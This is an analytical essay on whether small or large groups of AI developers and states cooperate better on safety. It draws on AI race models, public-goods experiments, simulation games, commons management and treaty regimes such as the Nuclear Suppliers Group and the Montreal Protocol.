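For example, suppose half the population follows the norm and a group needs half its members to do so. A member of a group of four is pivotal if exactly one of the other three follows the norm, which has a probability of 3/8. The table uses an expected loss of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, so a member does better by following the norm if the chance of being pivotal is above 0.2.

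| Group size | Followers needed | Chance of being pivotal if half the population follows | Average gain from following | Share of followers at which following pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.088 | 8–69% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.023 | 33–57% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.18 | −0.012 | None |

When half the population follows the norm, following it is advantageous in groups of up to 15 but not in larger ones. This limit grows roughly with the square of the ratio between the expected loss and the cost of following. If the expected loss were ten times the cost instead of five, the limit would be 63. A norm whose cost is small relative to the danger can therefore survive in much larger groups.

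The last column shows that small groups have two advantages. In groups of four, the norm can start to spread once 8 per cent of the population follows it, whereas groups of ten need 33 per cent. It also spreads further before it stalls, at 69 per cent rather than 57 per cent, though that still leaves nearly a third of researchers ignoring it. Beyond the stalling point, groups are so likely to succeed anyway that members do better by leaving the effort to others. Without random changes in behaviour, about 91 per cent of groups of four would succeed at their stalling point, compared with 77 per cent of groups of ten.

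The advantage of following the norm tends to fall as groups get larger. LaCroix and Mohseni claim to prove that it falls with every increase in group size, but rounding the required number of followers up to a whole number can create exceptions. If groups need half their members to follow the norm, a group of four needs two followers and a group of five needs three. When 90 per cent of the population follows the norm, a member's chance of being pivotal is 2.7 per cent in the group of four and 4.9 per cent in the group of five.

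This decline occurs because each member of a larger group is less likely to decide the outcome. Olson emphasised other causes, namely that breaches are harder to detect and members harder to organise in larger groups, but the model includes neither effect.

### From research groups to AI developers

LaCroix and Mohseni apply their results to a recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, was drafting for its 193 member states. Since UNESCO is neither small nor decentralised, they suggest it set general principles and let each state decide how to carry them out, much as Canada divides power between levels of government. They also recommend starting with a few modest commitments, because people who would accept several proposals individually may reject them as a package.

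In the model, a group's failure harms only its members. This assumption may be reasonable if the harm is a scandal that damages one laboratory's reputation. But one careless AI developer might harm everybody, including developers in groups that followed their norms.

If any group's failure brings the loss on the whole population, and each group still needs half its members to follow the norm, a member's choice matters only when its own group is exactly one follower short and every other group succeeds. With half the population following, the chance of this is about 0.00005 in groups of four, 0.003 in groups of ten, 0.02 in groups of twenty and 0.08 if all 100 researchers form a single group. Small groups are now a disadvantage rather than an advantage, because dividing the population creates more groups that can fail. If the loss were 20 times what a member gives up by following the norm,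 members would gain from following only in the single large group.

LaCroix and Mohseni also assume that people who say they will cooperate actually do so. In their UNESCO example, a state cooperates by ratifying the recommendation, but a state can ratify a text and then ignore it. The model is therefore better evidence about when parties will sign up than about whether they will comply afterwards. A small body might be better at noticing broken promises, but the model cannot show this because it contains none. LaCroix and Mohseni note in a footnote that cheap signals can be dishonest and that costly ones can promote honesty. This complicates their advice to keep costs low, because a commitment that is easy to make attracts more signatories but reveals less about which of them intend to keep it.

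The argument for voluntary membership assumes that cooperators do better when they can find one another. The simulations do not test this assumption because they assign researchers to groups at random. Voluntary groups would also tend to leave out the least careful developers, whose accidents could still affect the members.

Finally, the model has many groups, 25 when each has four members, and successful behaviour in one can spread to the others. A single club of three frontier developers is also small, but it has no large population of similar clubs to learn from.

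### More teams in a race

Another family of models has no governance body and varies the number of teams racing to build an AI system. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to be first. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

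A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At zero enmity, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The effect of extra teams is easiest to see when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has raised the chance of disaster by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, teams choose complete safety.

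In this case, the formula depends only on the product of enmity and the number of teams, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.2 are exactly as safe as two teams with an enmity of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and teams that know every team's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster at an enmity of 0.5.

| What teams know | µ = 1: two teams | µ = 1: five teams | µ = 4: two teams | µ = 4: five teams |
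|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only teams with low capability then take risks, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when there are more teams. This exception arises where the risk is already low. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two once µ, the importance of skill, exceeds about 3.8, where the chance of disaster is about 5 per cent. At an enmity of 1, the reversal comes at a µ of about 7.3, where the chance is about 2.5 per cent.

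Armstrong and colleagues warn that information about capabilities can increase the danger, and in their 2013 model teams are always safest when they have none. A leading team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh, in contrast, find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, but the two models give firms different opportunities to respond. Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so information helps them judge how much risk they need to take to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms adjust their speed continually, so each can respond when it sees the other pulling ahead. A safety body that shares information about capabilities therefore needs some way for its members to act on it together. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

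### One unsafe team among many

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which the size effect is stronger. Teams advance through rounds towards a large final prize and earn smaller amounts along the way. A safe team pays a cost in every round and moves at a speed of 1. An unsafe team avoids the cost and moves faster, at a speed of 1.5 in the main examples, but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. As in LaCroix and Mohseni's model, teams tend to copy strategies that earn more.

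In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income from individual rounds. Teams are then collectively better off if everyone is safe once the chance of a setback is above 33 per cent, whatever the number of teams. But imitation favours safe behaviour only if the chance is above 78 per cent with two teams, or 94 per cent with five. Between the two thresholds, the teams would all prefer safety but drift towards unsafe development. This range is 45 percentage points wide for two teams and 61 for five.

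Han and colleagues explain that a race with more teams is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. If each team independently had a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe team would be 19 per cent with two teams, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten. A safe team wins a share of the prize only if every other team is also safe, and the prize is then split among all of them.

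Under the same payoffs, a team may gain by abandoning an agreement that every team has joined. If five teams are safe, each gets a fifth of the prize. A single team that breaks away moves 1.5 times as fast and gets the whole prize unless it suffers a setback. It therefore gains by breaking away unless the chance of a setback is above 87 per cent. With two teams, the threshold is 67 per cent, because a team that stays in the agreement gets half the prize.

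Monitoring does little to change this in a short race. A team caught acting unsafely loses its income from the current round but can still win the prize, and Han and colleagues get the same result when the penalty lasts several rounds. A governance body would have to put the prize at risk, for instance by keeping an untested model off the market.

In a long race, income from individual rounds matters more than the prize, and adding teams can make them collectively less willing to choose safety. Suppose teams share a market worth 6 per round, safety costs each of them 1, and nobody monitors them. Two teams earn 2 each if both are safe, or 3 each if both are unsafe and avoid a setback. Five teams earn only 0.2 each if all are safe, or 1.2 each if all are unsafe and avoid a setback. Two teams therefore collectively prefer safety once the chance of a setback exceeds 33 per cent, but with five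 teams it must exceed 83 per cent. These calculations count only the developers' earnings. If an accident would also harm the public, unsafe development could be bad for society even when every developer prefers it.

In another version of their model, Han and colleagues let an unsafe team's setback also reduce the earnings of safe teams in the same race. Spreading the harm this way does not by itself make developers more careful. In a short race, the thresholds stay the same because a safe team that loses to an unsafe one has already missed the prize. In a long race, unsafe behaviour becomes more common because safe teams pay for safety and still suffer from their rivals' setbacks.

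### Recent models with few players

Most of the recent models have two players and show that even a small field can race. Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, for example, includes a strategy they call pacing, in which the leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond the current state of safety research, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. A firm that is behind keeps racing.

Whether both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety research depends on how much growth they would give up. Suppose racing together would increase each firm's profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety research advances at half the firms' maximum speed. Keeping to that speed reduces their annual growth by 5 percentage points, so both do better by keeping to it than by racing if the effective risk of disaster is above 5 per cent a year. Faster safety research reduces the growth they give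 up and makes restraint easier to sustain. But if the risk is low enough, both firms may race even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can, so reducing the number of developers to two does not guarantee restraint.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models a symmetric race between two players who might cause a shared catastrophe. According to the paper, private companies and smaller states could add players to the real race, but its main qualitative result would still hold. This does not show how large any effect of adding players would be.

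Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, varied the number of players from two to five in a version of Han's race played by language models. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Unsafe behaviour did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between language models.

This is weak evidence against a size effect among real developers. Pham and colleagues describe the results as exploratory, and their checks showed that a model could recall the rules while losing track of the state of the race. Relabelling the actions could also change a model's choices. The payoffs also changed with the number of players. The market was worth 4 per round at every size and acting safely always reduced a player's payoff by 1, so two safe players earned 1 each per round, while five safe players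 lost 0.2 each. A clear rise in unsafe behaviour could therefore have come from these lower returns as easily as from more rivals.

Other work assumes an effect of group size instead of deriving it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, lists the presence of several independent actors as one of five conditions for a severe coordination failure, and measures severity partly by the number and variety of those actors. An index built this way cannot test whether larger groups cooperate less.

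The premise that developers are tempted to race is open to dispute. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) represent the usual argument for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a Prisoner's Dilemma between two actors. AGI here means AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this argument because they think racing is more dangerous and less rewarding than its supporters claim. Racing could lead to a loss of control over AI or provoke a preventive war, and the winner might not gain lasting dominance. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but argue that each side can influence what the other does. If they are right, the situation is closer to a Stag Hunt, and building trust would achieve more than it can in the races that Armstrong and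 Han describe. They consider only two actors, so their argument does not show how hard it would be to build that trust among ten.

### Fewer racers or fewer members

The racing models support the claim that a field with fewer competing developers is usually safer. They do not show that a safety body with fewer members works better, because the models count competitors, and a developer excluded from the body is still a competitor.

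Armstrong's formula can illustrate the difference between merging teams and setting up a forum. Suppose five teams know nothing about anyone's capability, µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 60 per cent. If three of the teams merge, and the new team is no more capable than the others, three racers remain and the chance falls to 33 per cent. If the same three teams set up a forum but compete as before, there are still five racers and the chance stays at 60 per cent. A forum of all five that reduced enmity from 0.5 to 0.3 would also lower the chance to 33 per cent.

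The forum of three could still help if its members kept an agreement to be safer than the race would otherwise allow. Armstrong and colleagues mention such agreements but do not model how teams would reach or enforce them. In Han's short race, an agreement among three or even four of the five teams would still let at least one outsider win by being unsafe. Leaving teams out is therefore a serious weakness of a small body here, however much its members trust one another.

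The number of parties that negotiate can also differ from the number that the rules cover. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition open to more than two states, with an executive council that at first consists only of the United States and China. These two states would do most of the bargaining, but the restrictions would apply to every member. The council would make proactive decisions by consensus, and a separate technical body would support the coalition's work. The director-general could immediately change certain limits, such as those on computing power, if waiting would create a security risk.

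Whether such an agreement lasts depends on what a member could gain by leaving it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two major states or blocs that can either cooperate or resume racing. Their agreement is more stable if defecting first adds little to a side's chance of winning and if cooperation greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe. On this reasoning, a state close to the frontier would have the most to gain by leaving, but an agreement without it would leave a serious competitor free to race.

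## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

Formal models have to assume how developers respond to extra rivals or partners. Laboratory experiments can measure how people respond, by putting similar people into groups of different sizes and keeping the incentives comparable. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) tested whether groups of 4, 8 and 12 people could set up an institution that would bind its members to cooperate, a task much like founding a safety body.

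### Volunteering, voting and contributing

The players were 308 students in 14 groups of four, 15 groups of eight and 11 groups of twelve. Each group stayed together for 20 rounds. In every round, each student received 10 points to keep or put into a common project. Each point put into the project became 2.4 points, which the whole group shared equally. A contributor therefore got back 0.6 of each point in a group of four, 0.3 in a group of eight and 0.2 in a group of twelve.

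A round had three stages:

1. Each student independently said whether they were willing to commit all 10 points to the project.
2. The volunteers learned how many of them there were and voted on whether to make the commitment binding. One vote against was enough to cancel it.
3. Everyone contributed. If the vote had passed, the software moved each volunteer's 10 points into the project and charged each of them one more point for the institution. Students who had not volunteered gave as much or as little as they liked. If the vote had failed, so did everybody else.

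The volunteers resemble AI companies that offer to accept binding tests, while the others resemble companies that stay outside and enjoy the lower risk.

Coalitions that cover the same share of the group earn the same profit per member at every group size. If three-quarters join (3 of 4, 6 of 8 or 9 of 12), each member ends the round with 17 points and each outsider who gives nothing gets 28. If everyone joins, each gets 23. If half join, each member gets 11, just above the 10 that everyone has when nobody contributes, so half the group is the critical group. Students who cared only about their own points should have formed coalitions of that size at every group size and left the other half to free-ride.

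(The English translation of the instructions gives the return in groups of twelve as 0.15, which would make their coalitions less profitable. This is probably a misprint, since a total of 2.4 shared among twelve is 0.2, and it does not affect the comparison between four and eight.)

The results were very different from that prediction.

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
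| Rounds in which a binding institution formed | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 | 5.99 | 3.17 | 2.40 |
| Average contribution when an institution formed | 9.16 | 9.24 | 8.65 |
| Average contribution when the vote failed | 3.70 | 2.15 | 1.60 |

Institutions formed less often in larger groups. Most of the drop came between four and eight members, and the rates for eight and twelve did not differ significantly. Practice helped only a little, and in the last ten rounds institutions formed 43, 17 and 15 per cent of the time in groups of four, eight and twelve respectively. The coalitions that formed covered between 77 and 90 per cent of the group on average, so students were turning down smaller coalitions that would have made them money.

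Once an institution existed, contributions hardly varied with size, but this is little evidence about compliance, because the software collected the points and no member could cheat. The experiment tests whether a group can agree to binding rules, but a real safety body would also have to inspect its members.

### How one voter in five can block an agreement

Detemple and Kosfeld trace much of the failure to coalitions that covered at least three-quarters of the group but left someone out. Groups of four approved 44 per cent of these near-full coalitions, groups of eight 11 per cent and groups of twelve 13 per cent. Most students who voted on such coalitions were willing to go ahead, but about 20 per cent voted against every one of them. These students almost always voted yes when the coalition included everybody, so they objected only to being bound while somebody else was not.

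The share of consistent objectors did not differ significantly between group sizes, but larger groups were more likely to include at least one. If each of n members has an independent 20 per cent chance of being a consistent objector, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Group size | At least one objector, calculated | At least one objector, observed | Half or more are objectors, calculated |
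|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 42% | 18% |
| 8 | 83% | 77% | 6% |
| 12 | 93% | 90% | 2% |

The observed figures are lower partly because some members never volunteered for a near-full coalition and so never had a chance to block one. With only 10 to 13 groups of each size, the difference between groups of four and eight could be due to chance, though the difference between four and twelve probably is not.

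The last column shows how much the outcome depends on the voting rule, as in the earlier example of testing periods. If a simple majority were enough, objectors would have to make up at least half the group to block agreement, and larger groups would be less likely to fail because their makeup is usually close to the average. Changing only the voting rule could move the same twelve people from near-certain deadlock to near-certain agreement.

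Detemple and Kosfeld doubt that majority voting is an easy solution, because somebody must have the authority to bind the members who lose the vote. They point out that the European Union's emissions trading system can use majority voting because it rests on existing institutions, while the Paris climate agreement gave up formal enforcement. Requiring smaller contributions may not help either. They cite an earlier experiment in which letting groups of ten agree on a lower minimum contribution did no better than requiring the full amount.

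### Holdouts who stay out

Vetoes could put pressure on holdouts. When a veto blocks a near-full coalition, the people outside it can no longer free-ride, and they would earn more in a coalition of everyone than with no institution. Holdouts volunteered in the next round 45 per cent of the time in groups of four and 28 per cent of the time in groups of eight and twelve.

Larger groups also tend to have more holdouts to win over. Suppose all the existing volunteers stay in. A group of four with one holdout then has a 45 per cent chance of reaching a full coalition in the next round, while a group of eight with two holdouts has a chance of about 8 per cent if the two decide independently. Of the coalitions that volunteers formed, 37 per cent were full in groups of four, 12 per cent in groups of eight and 2 per cent in groups of twelve.

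Groups of four approved 41 per cent of the coalitions they put to a vote, and groups of eight approved 15 per cent. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much each of the two obstacles mattered. If groups of eight had voted as they did but had put forward full, near-full and smaller coalitions in the same proportions as groups of four, they would have approved about 35 per cent. If they had kept their own mix of coalitions but voted like groups of four, they would have approved about 31 per cent. Removing either obstacle would have closed most of the gap, though the first estimate is shaky because only five of the fifteen groups of eight ever reached a full coalition.

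Students also guessed how many of their fellow members would volunteer, which is a simple measure of trust. On average, they guessed 69 per cent of the group in groups of four, 60 per cent in groups of eight and 62 per cent in groups of twelve, differences that were not statistically significant. Trust in a typical member therefore changed little with group size. But students who expect about two-thirds of members to volunteer have some hope that everyone will in a group of four, and almost none in a group of twelve.

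Students in larger groups also gave less after a failed vote, when they could still contribute voluntarily. If groups of eight had given as much after failed votes as groups of four did, their overall average would have been about 4.5 points instead of 3.17. Disappointment may be part of the reason, since volunteers gave less in groups where more votes failed. Another reason is probably that each contribution brought the contributor a smaller return.

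Composition mattered as well as size. Among groups of the same size, those with objectors approved fewer near-full coalitions. A body might therefore grow without becoming more prone to deadlock if it chose its members carefully. If only 5 per cent of potential members were consistent objectors, a body of twelve would have a 46 per cent chance of including at least one, compared with 59 per cent for a body of four at the rate found in the experiment.

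The objectors could be hard to identify in advance. They did not differ significantly from other students in age, sex, field of study or understanding of the rules. But they expected fewer people to volunteer, on average 55 per cent of the group, while the other students expected 68 per cent. For an AI safety body, it would probably be more useful to ask each company directly whether it would accept binding tests while a named rival stayed outside.

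### Groups that rely on voluntary contributions

In Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment, the individual return fell as groups grew, and in theory a lower return makes cooperation harder to sustain in a repeated game. Older experiments, which have no institutions or votes, separate the effect of a lower return from the effect of group size. Each member divides tokens between a private account and a group account, usually for ten rounds, and each token in the group account pays the same amount to every member.

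*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of 4 and 10. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100, in 87 experiments with 1,908 participants. *Cooperation in small groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2015) added groups of 2 and 3. For *Public good provision by large groups* (2019), Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues linked laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 students could play at once for very small individual returns.

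The table shows the average share of tokens that members contributed. Nosenzo and colleagues compiled the figures for the other studies, using a 2012 working paper for the German experiments.

| Study | Lower individual return | Higher individual return |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac and Walker | Return 0.3: 13% (4 members), 29% (10) | Return 0.75: 50% (4), 46% (10) |
| Isaac and colleagues | Return 0.3: 18% (4), 26% (10), 44% (40), 40% (100) | Return 0.75: 43% (4), 44% (10), 39% (40), 38% (100) |
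| Nosenzo and colleagues | Return 0.3: 11% (4), 23% (8) | Return 0.75: 72% (2), 55% (3), 65% (4), 49% (8) |
| Weimann and colleagues | Return 0.02: 11% (60), 13% (100) | Return 0.04: 20% (60), 23% (100) |

Larger groups mostly did as well as small ones or better when the individual return was held constant, but they did worse when a larger group meant a smaller return. In Isaac and Walker's experiments, a contributed token was worth 3 tokens in total to the group, whether four people each received 0.75 or ten people each received 0.3. The groups of four contributed 50 per cent of their tokens, and the groups of ten contributed 29 per cent. This comparison most resembles Detemple and Kosfeld's design, and the effect is in the same direction.

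Large groups may do better because their members have more to gain from cooperating. In the experiments by Isaac and colleagues, full cooperation at a return of 0.3 would have earned each member an extra 10 cents per round in a group of four and an extra $14.50 in a group of 100. Most of these students played over several days for extra credit in an economics course, and the software counted a missed decision as a contribution of zero. More than a third of decisions were missing in the later rounds in groups of 100, so the averages understate how much the participating students contributed. Three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session contributed more than the groups playing for credit, so the method of payment is unlikely to explain the large groups' better results.

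Weimann and colleagues think cooperation depends on how obvious its benefits are. Cooperation benefits a group of n members only if the individual return is above 1/n, so they use the gap between the return and 1/n as a measure. With a return of 0.02, the gap was 0.003 for 60 members and 0.01 for 100, and contributions were 11 and 13 per cent. With a return of 0.04, the gaps were 0.023 and 0.03, and contributions were 20 and 23 per cent. Contributions therefore rose with the gap, and halving the return affected them far more than changing the number of members. A safety body of any size might gain from showing its members clearly what a common norm would be worth to them.

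Nosenzo and colleagues found that small groups sustained cooperation better when the return was 0.75. Students in every group size began by contributing about three-quarters of their tokens. Pairs kept this up until the last round, but contributions fell in larger groups, fastest in groups of eight. One explanation they discuss is again the "bad apple". Many people cooperate only while others do, so a single defector can bring down the whole group's contributions. With a return of 0.3, cooperation was low from the start, so a defector had less cooperation to undermine.

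Nosenzo and colleagues also review experiments in which students play competing firms. Two firms often manage to keep prices up, whereas markets with four or five tend to be competitive. Frontier developers are also commercial rivals, so these experiments may be better evidence than public goods games that small groups cooperate more easily. But cooperation between these firms harms their customers, as it would in Askell and colleagues' example of a price war.

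Only pairs with a high return came close to full cooperation in the table. Weimann and colleagues are right that contributions in large groups did not fall to zero, as Olson's theory suggests they would, but a contribution rate of 40 per cent would offer little protection if one badly tested model could cause a disaster.

### Four teams in a race to advanced AI

In these experiments, every member had the same endowment and faced the same return, so the results cannot show how a dominant developer would behave in a body of smaller ones. Simulation games have more varied players, but researchers have less control over the conditions. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the development of advanced AI. Three of the researchers helped design the exercise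 and ran it between September 2020 and July 2024.

In the standard game, two teams play states, typically the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team decides how to divide its AI research and may take two policy actions of its own invention, such as offering a treaty or stealing a rival's algorithms. It may keep either decision secret from the other teams. A facilitator then decides what happens. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but some outcomes count as a loss for everyone.

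Most games had 8 to 12 players. The players included staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, as well as students. In at least 10 of the games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. These players knew far more about AI than the students in the economics experiments.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report qualitatively that cooperation was hard and that teams usually achieved it only when a government stepped in, for example by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it. Even teams that had agreed to slow down and focus on safety struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Companies generally raced each other, and stressed safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. Yet good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate.

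The basic game always has four teams, so it cannot show whether six would do worse, but it does suggest that having only four parties does not guarantee trust. Which parties sided together seems to have mattered more than how many there were. Companies usually sided with their own governments, which turned the four parties into two national blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The facilitators came to think that the best outcomes often depended on an agreement that guaranteed the autonomy of states with opposing ideologies. A body made up only of American companies would not include the parties to such an agreement.

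These conclusions depend heavily on the facilitators, who helped to design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote up what they had learned. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. The game also assumes a race from the start, and one of its purposes is to raise players' awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Many players came from groups already concerned about those risks. The games are more useful for showing how agreements might break down than for estimating how often they would.

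### From students to companies and states

In the economics experiments, the experimenters chose the group sizes, so a group's success could not have affected its size, as it can in the field when an institution that works attracts members. Detemple and Kosfeld's results for groups of four also largely replicate those of an earlier experiment, which makes the contrast with larger groups more convincing.

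But the difference in earnings between a coalition of everyone and no institution was only 13 points, or €7.80, in the one round that counted for payment. A student can afford to give up that much to make a point about fairness, but a company with billions at stake might vote for any agreement that left it better off, even if a rival stayed outside. In that case, vetoes would be rarer than in the laboratory and the effect of size would be weaker.

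Commercial rivalry could also make vetoes more common. In the experiment, outsiders benefited from the coalition but took nothing away from its members, whereas an AI company could lose customers to a rival that skips tests. That risk gives the company a financial reason to veto as well as a moral one. A state would have a similar reason if it feared that a rival outside the coalition would gain a military advantage.

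The students in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment could not talk to each other either, and never learned who else was in their group. Company executives and diplomats can bargain, make side payments, and damage the reputation of a partner that holds out. These options might help a group of eight get further than the students did, but they might help a group of four even more, since it has fewer relationships to maintain.

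Some much larger groups do organise themselves outside the laboratory. Detemple and Kosfeld cite field research in which groups of 60 to 80 households were more successful at collective action than smaller or larger ones. They leave open how such groups overcome the difficulties that their student participants had in groups of only eight.

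## What earlier international and industry regimes show

Outside the laboratory, members choose whether to join, and many wait to see whether the body works. In *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action*, Poteete and Ostrom (2004) warned of this problem in communities that manage forests together, where a group's size may be a sign of its success rather than a cause of it.

Larger clubs may have better compliance records because good compliance attracts members. Suppose twenty clubs start with five members each. Ten comply well, for reasons unrelated to size, and each of those ten attracts ten newcomers. A researcher who later finds that all the clubs of fifteen comply well and none of the clubs of five do could easily conclude that larger clubs work better. Comparisons can also mislead when clubs take on problems of different difficulty. States readily sign treaties that ask little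 of them, so broad treaties often have excellent compliance records, as Downs and colleagues warned. Small clubs often take on problems that larger bodies have failed to solve, which makes their record look worse.

### Forest guards and medium-sized groups

Agrawal and Goyal (2001), in *Group Size and Collective Action*, studied 28 village forest councils in the Kumaon hills of northern India. Councils could hire a guard to stop illegal cutting and grazing, and medium-sized councils organised this monitoring best. A guard's wage is much the same whether thirty households share it or eighty, so small councils struggled to raise the money. Large councils had more households to collect from but found it harder to keep non-payers out of the forest.

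Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, studied China's Wolong Nature Reserve, where groups of households each monitored a parcel of forest. After controlling for other factors that might have explained the results, they also found that groups of intermediate size put the most effort into monitoring and that their parcels gained the most forest cover.

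The best group size in such studies depends on how much monitoring costs and how much each member can pay. An AI safety body would need a team of evaluators instead of a guard. Three wealthy companies could afford such a team, so the shortage of money that held back small villages would hardly affect them.

Larger groups can also succeed if their members have enough in common. FAO's *The twin issues of group size and homogeneity* describes how the Kuna people of Panama manage their natural resources on a large scale, including a park and botanical sanctuary of 600 square kilometres. It attributes much of their success to strong authority and shared norms.

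Evidence about states is thinner. Patrick (2015), in *The New "New Multilateralism"*, on balance welcomes the growing use of small, informal coalitions, but sees little concrete evidence that they deliver better results than formal organisations.

### Five regimes side by side

Safety regimes are too few and too varied to compare with the methods used to study forests. Comparing several on the same points can still show whether size could plausibly explain their results. The five regimes below all lasted long enough to become well known, so they cannot show how often new bodies collapse.

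| Regime | Members at the start and now | Share of the risky activity | Decision rule | Verification | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 states; now 48 | Most major exporters | Consensus | Members report refused exports; international inspectors check buyers | Stricter rules; effect on the spread of weapons unknown |
| Montreal Protocol | 29 states and the European Community; now 198 parties | 82% of CFC consumption at the start; now almost all | Two-thirds can tighten existing limits | National reports; independent measurements of the air | About 99% of controlled substances gone |
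| Basel Committee | 12 countries; now 28 jurisdictions | Most cross-border banking at the start | Consensus | Little at first; peer assessments since 2012 | Higher capital ratios, but a banking crisis in 2008 |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | All US nuclear utilities, more than 50; now fewer after mergers | All US commercial reactors | A board of industry executives | Teams inspect each plant | Fewer emergency shutdowns; no comparison group |
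| Responsible Care (US) | Fewer than 200 companies, then and now | About 90% of capacity for basic chemicals | The trade association sets the codes | Self-assessment at first; outside certification from the 2000s | Slower cuts in emissions than at non-members, but fewer accidents |

### Nuclear suppliers

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which showed that a state could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven supplier states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded with talks in London on what to require of buyers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had 15 participants when its first guidelines appeared in 1978, 26 by 1990 and 48 after Serbia joined in 2013, according to the joining dates it publishes.

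The Nuclear Suppliers Group repeatedly tightened its guidelines as it grew, whereas the early guidelines should have been the most demanding if small bodies reach deeper agreements. The group did not meet regularly between 1978 and 1991. In 1992 it adopted controls on 67 categories of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. It also began to require that buyers other than the recognised nuclear-weapon states accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, members agreed in 2004 that they could block an unlisted export if they suspected it would go to a weapons programme. The original guidelines had asked exporters to "exercise restraint" over enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs, and a later revision added specific criteria for judging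 such sales.

The tightening in 1992 followed the discovery that Iraq had bought dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them in a secret weapons programme, according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative. France and West Germany, which had resisted the demand for full inspections in the 1970s, had also dropped their opposition around 1990. Because the group decided by consensus, these two exporters could hold it back when it had seven members, and a much larger group could act once they had changed their minds. Composition and the discovery in Iraq therefore explain the change better than size does.

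Growth also eased a commercial problem. An exporter that refuses a suspicious order loses the sale, and gains no safety if another exporter accepts it. Members of the group therefore notify one another when they refuse to export dual-use goods, and consult the government that refused before approving such a transfer. Each additional supplier that follows this rule leaves a buyer with one fewer alternative source. A larger membership thus lowers exposure, and low exposure is one of the five factors that Askell and colleagues identified.

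The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules are not binding, and no formal mechanism enforces them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check what buyers do with nuclear material, but nobody inspects the suppliers' licensing decisions in the same way. NTI notes that Russia sold nuclear fuel to India on safety grounds before the group exempted India from the full-inspection rule in 2008. There is also no good way to measure how many weapons programmes the group prevented. Pakistan and North Korea both built nuclear weapons while the group was growing, but more states might have done so without it.

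### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol's requirements also became stricter as more countries joined. The original 1987 text required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

Early compliance with the Montreal Protocol was less impressive than it looks, because the treaty at first required some members to do little more than they would have done anyway. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, found that the cuts countries made in CFC emissions in the late 1980s were consistent with each acting in its own interest. Rich countries had strong reasons to fear skin cancer, and a few large chemical companies expected to profit from substitutes.

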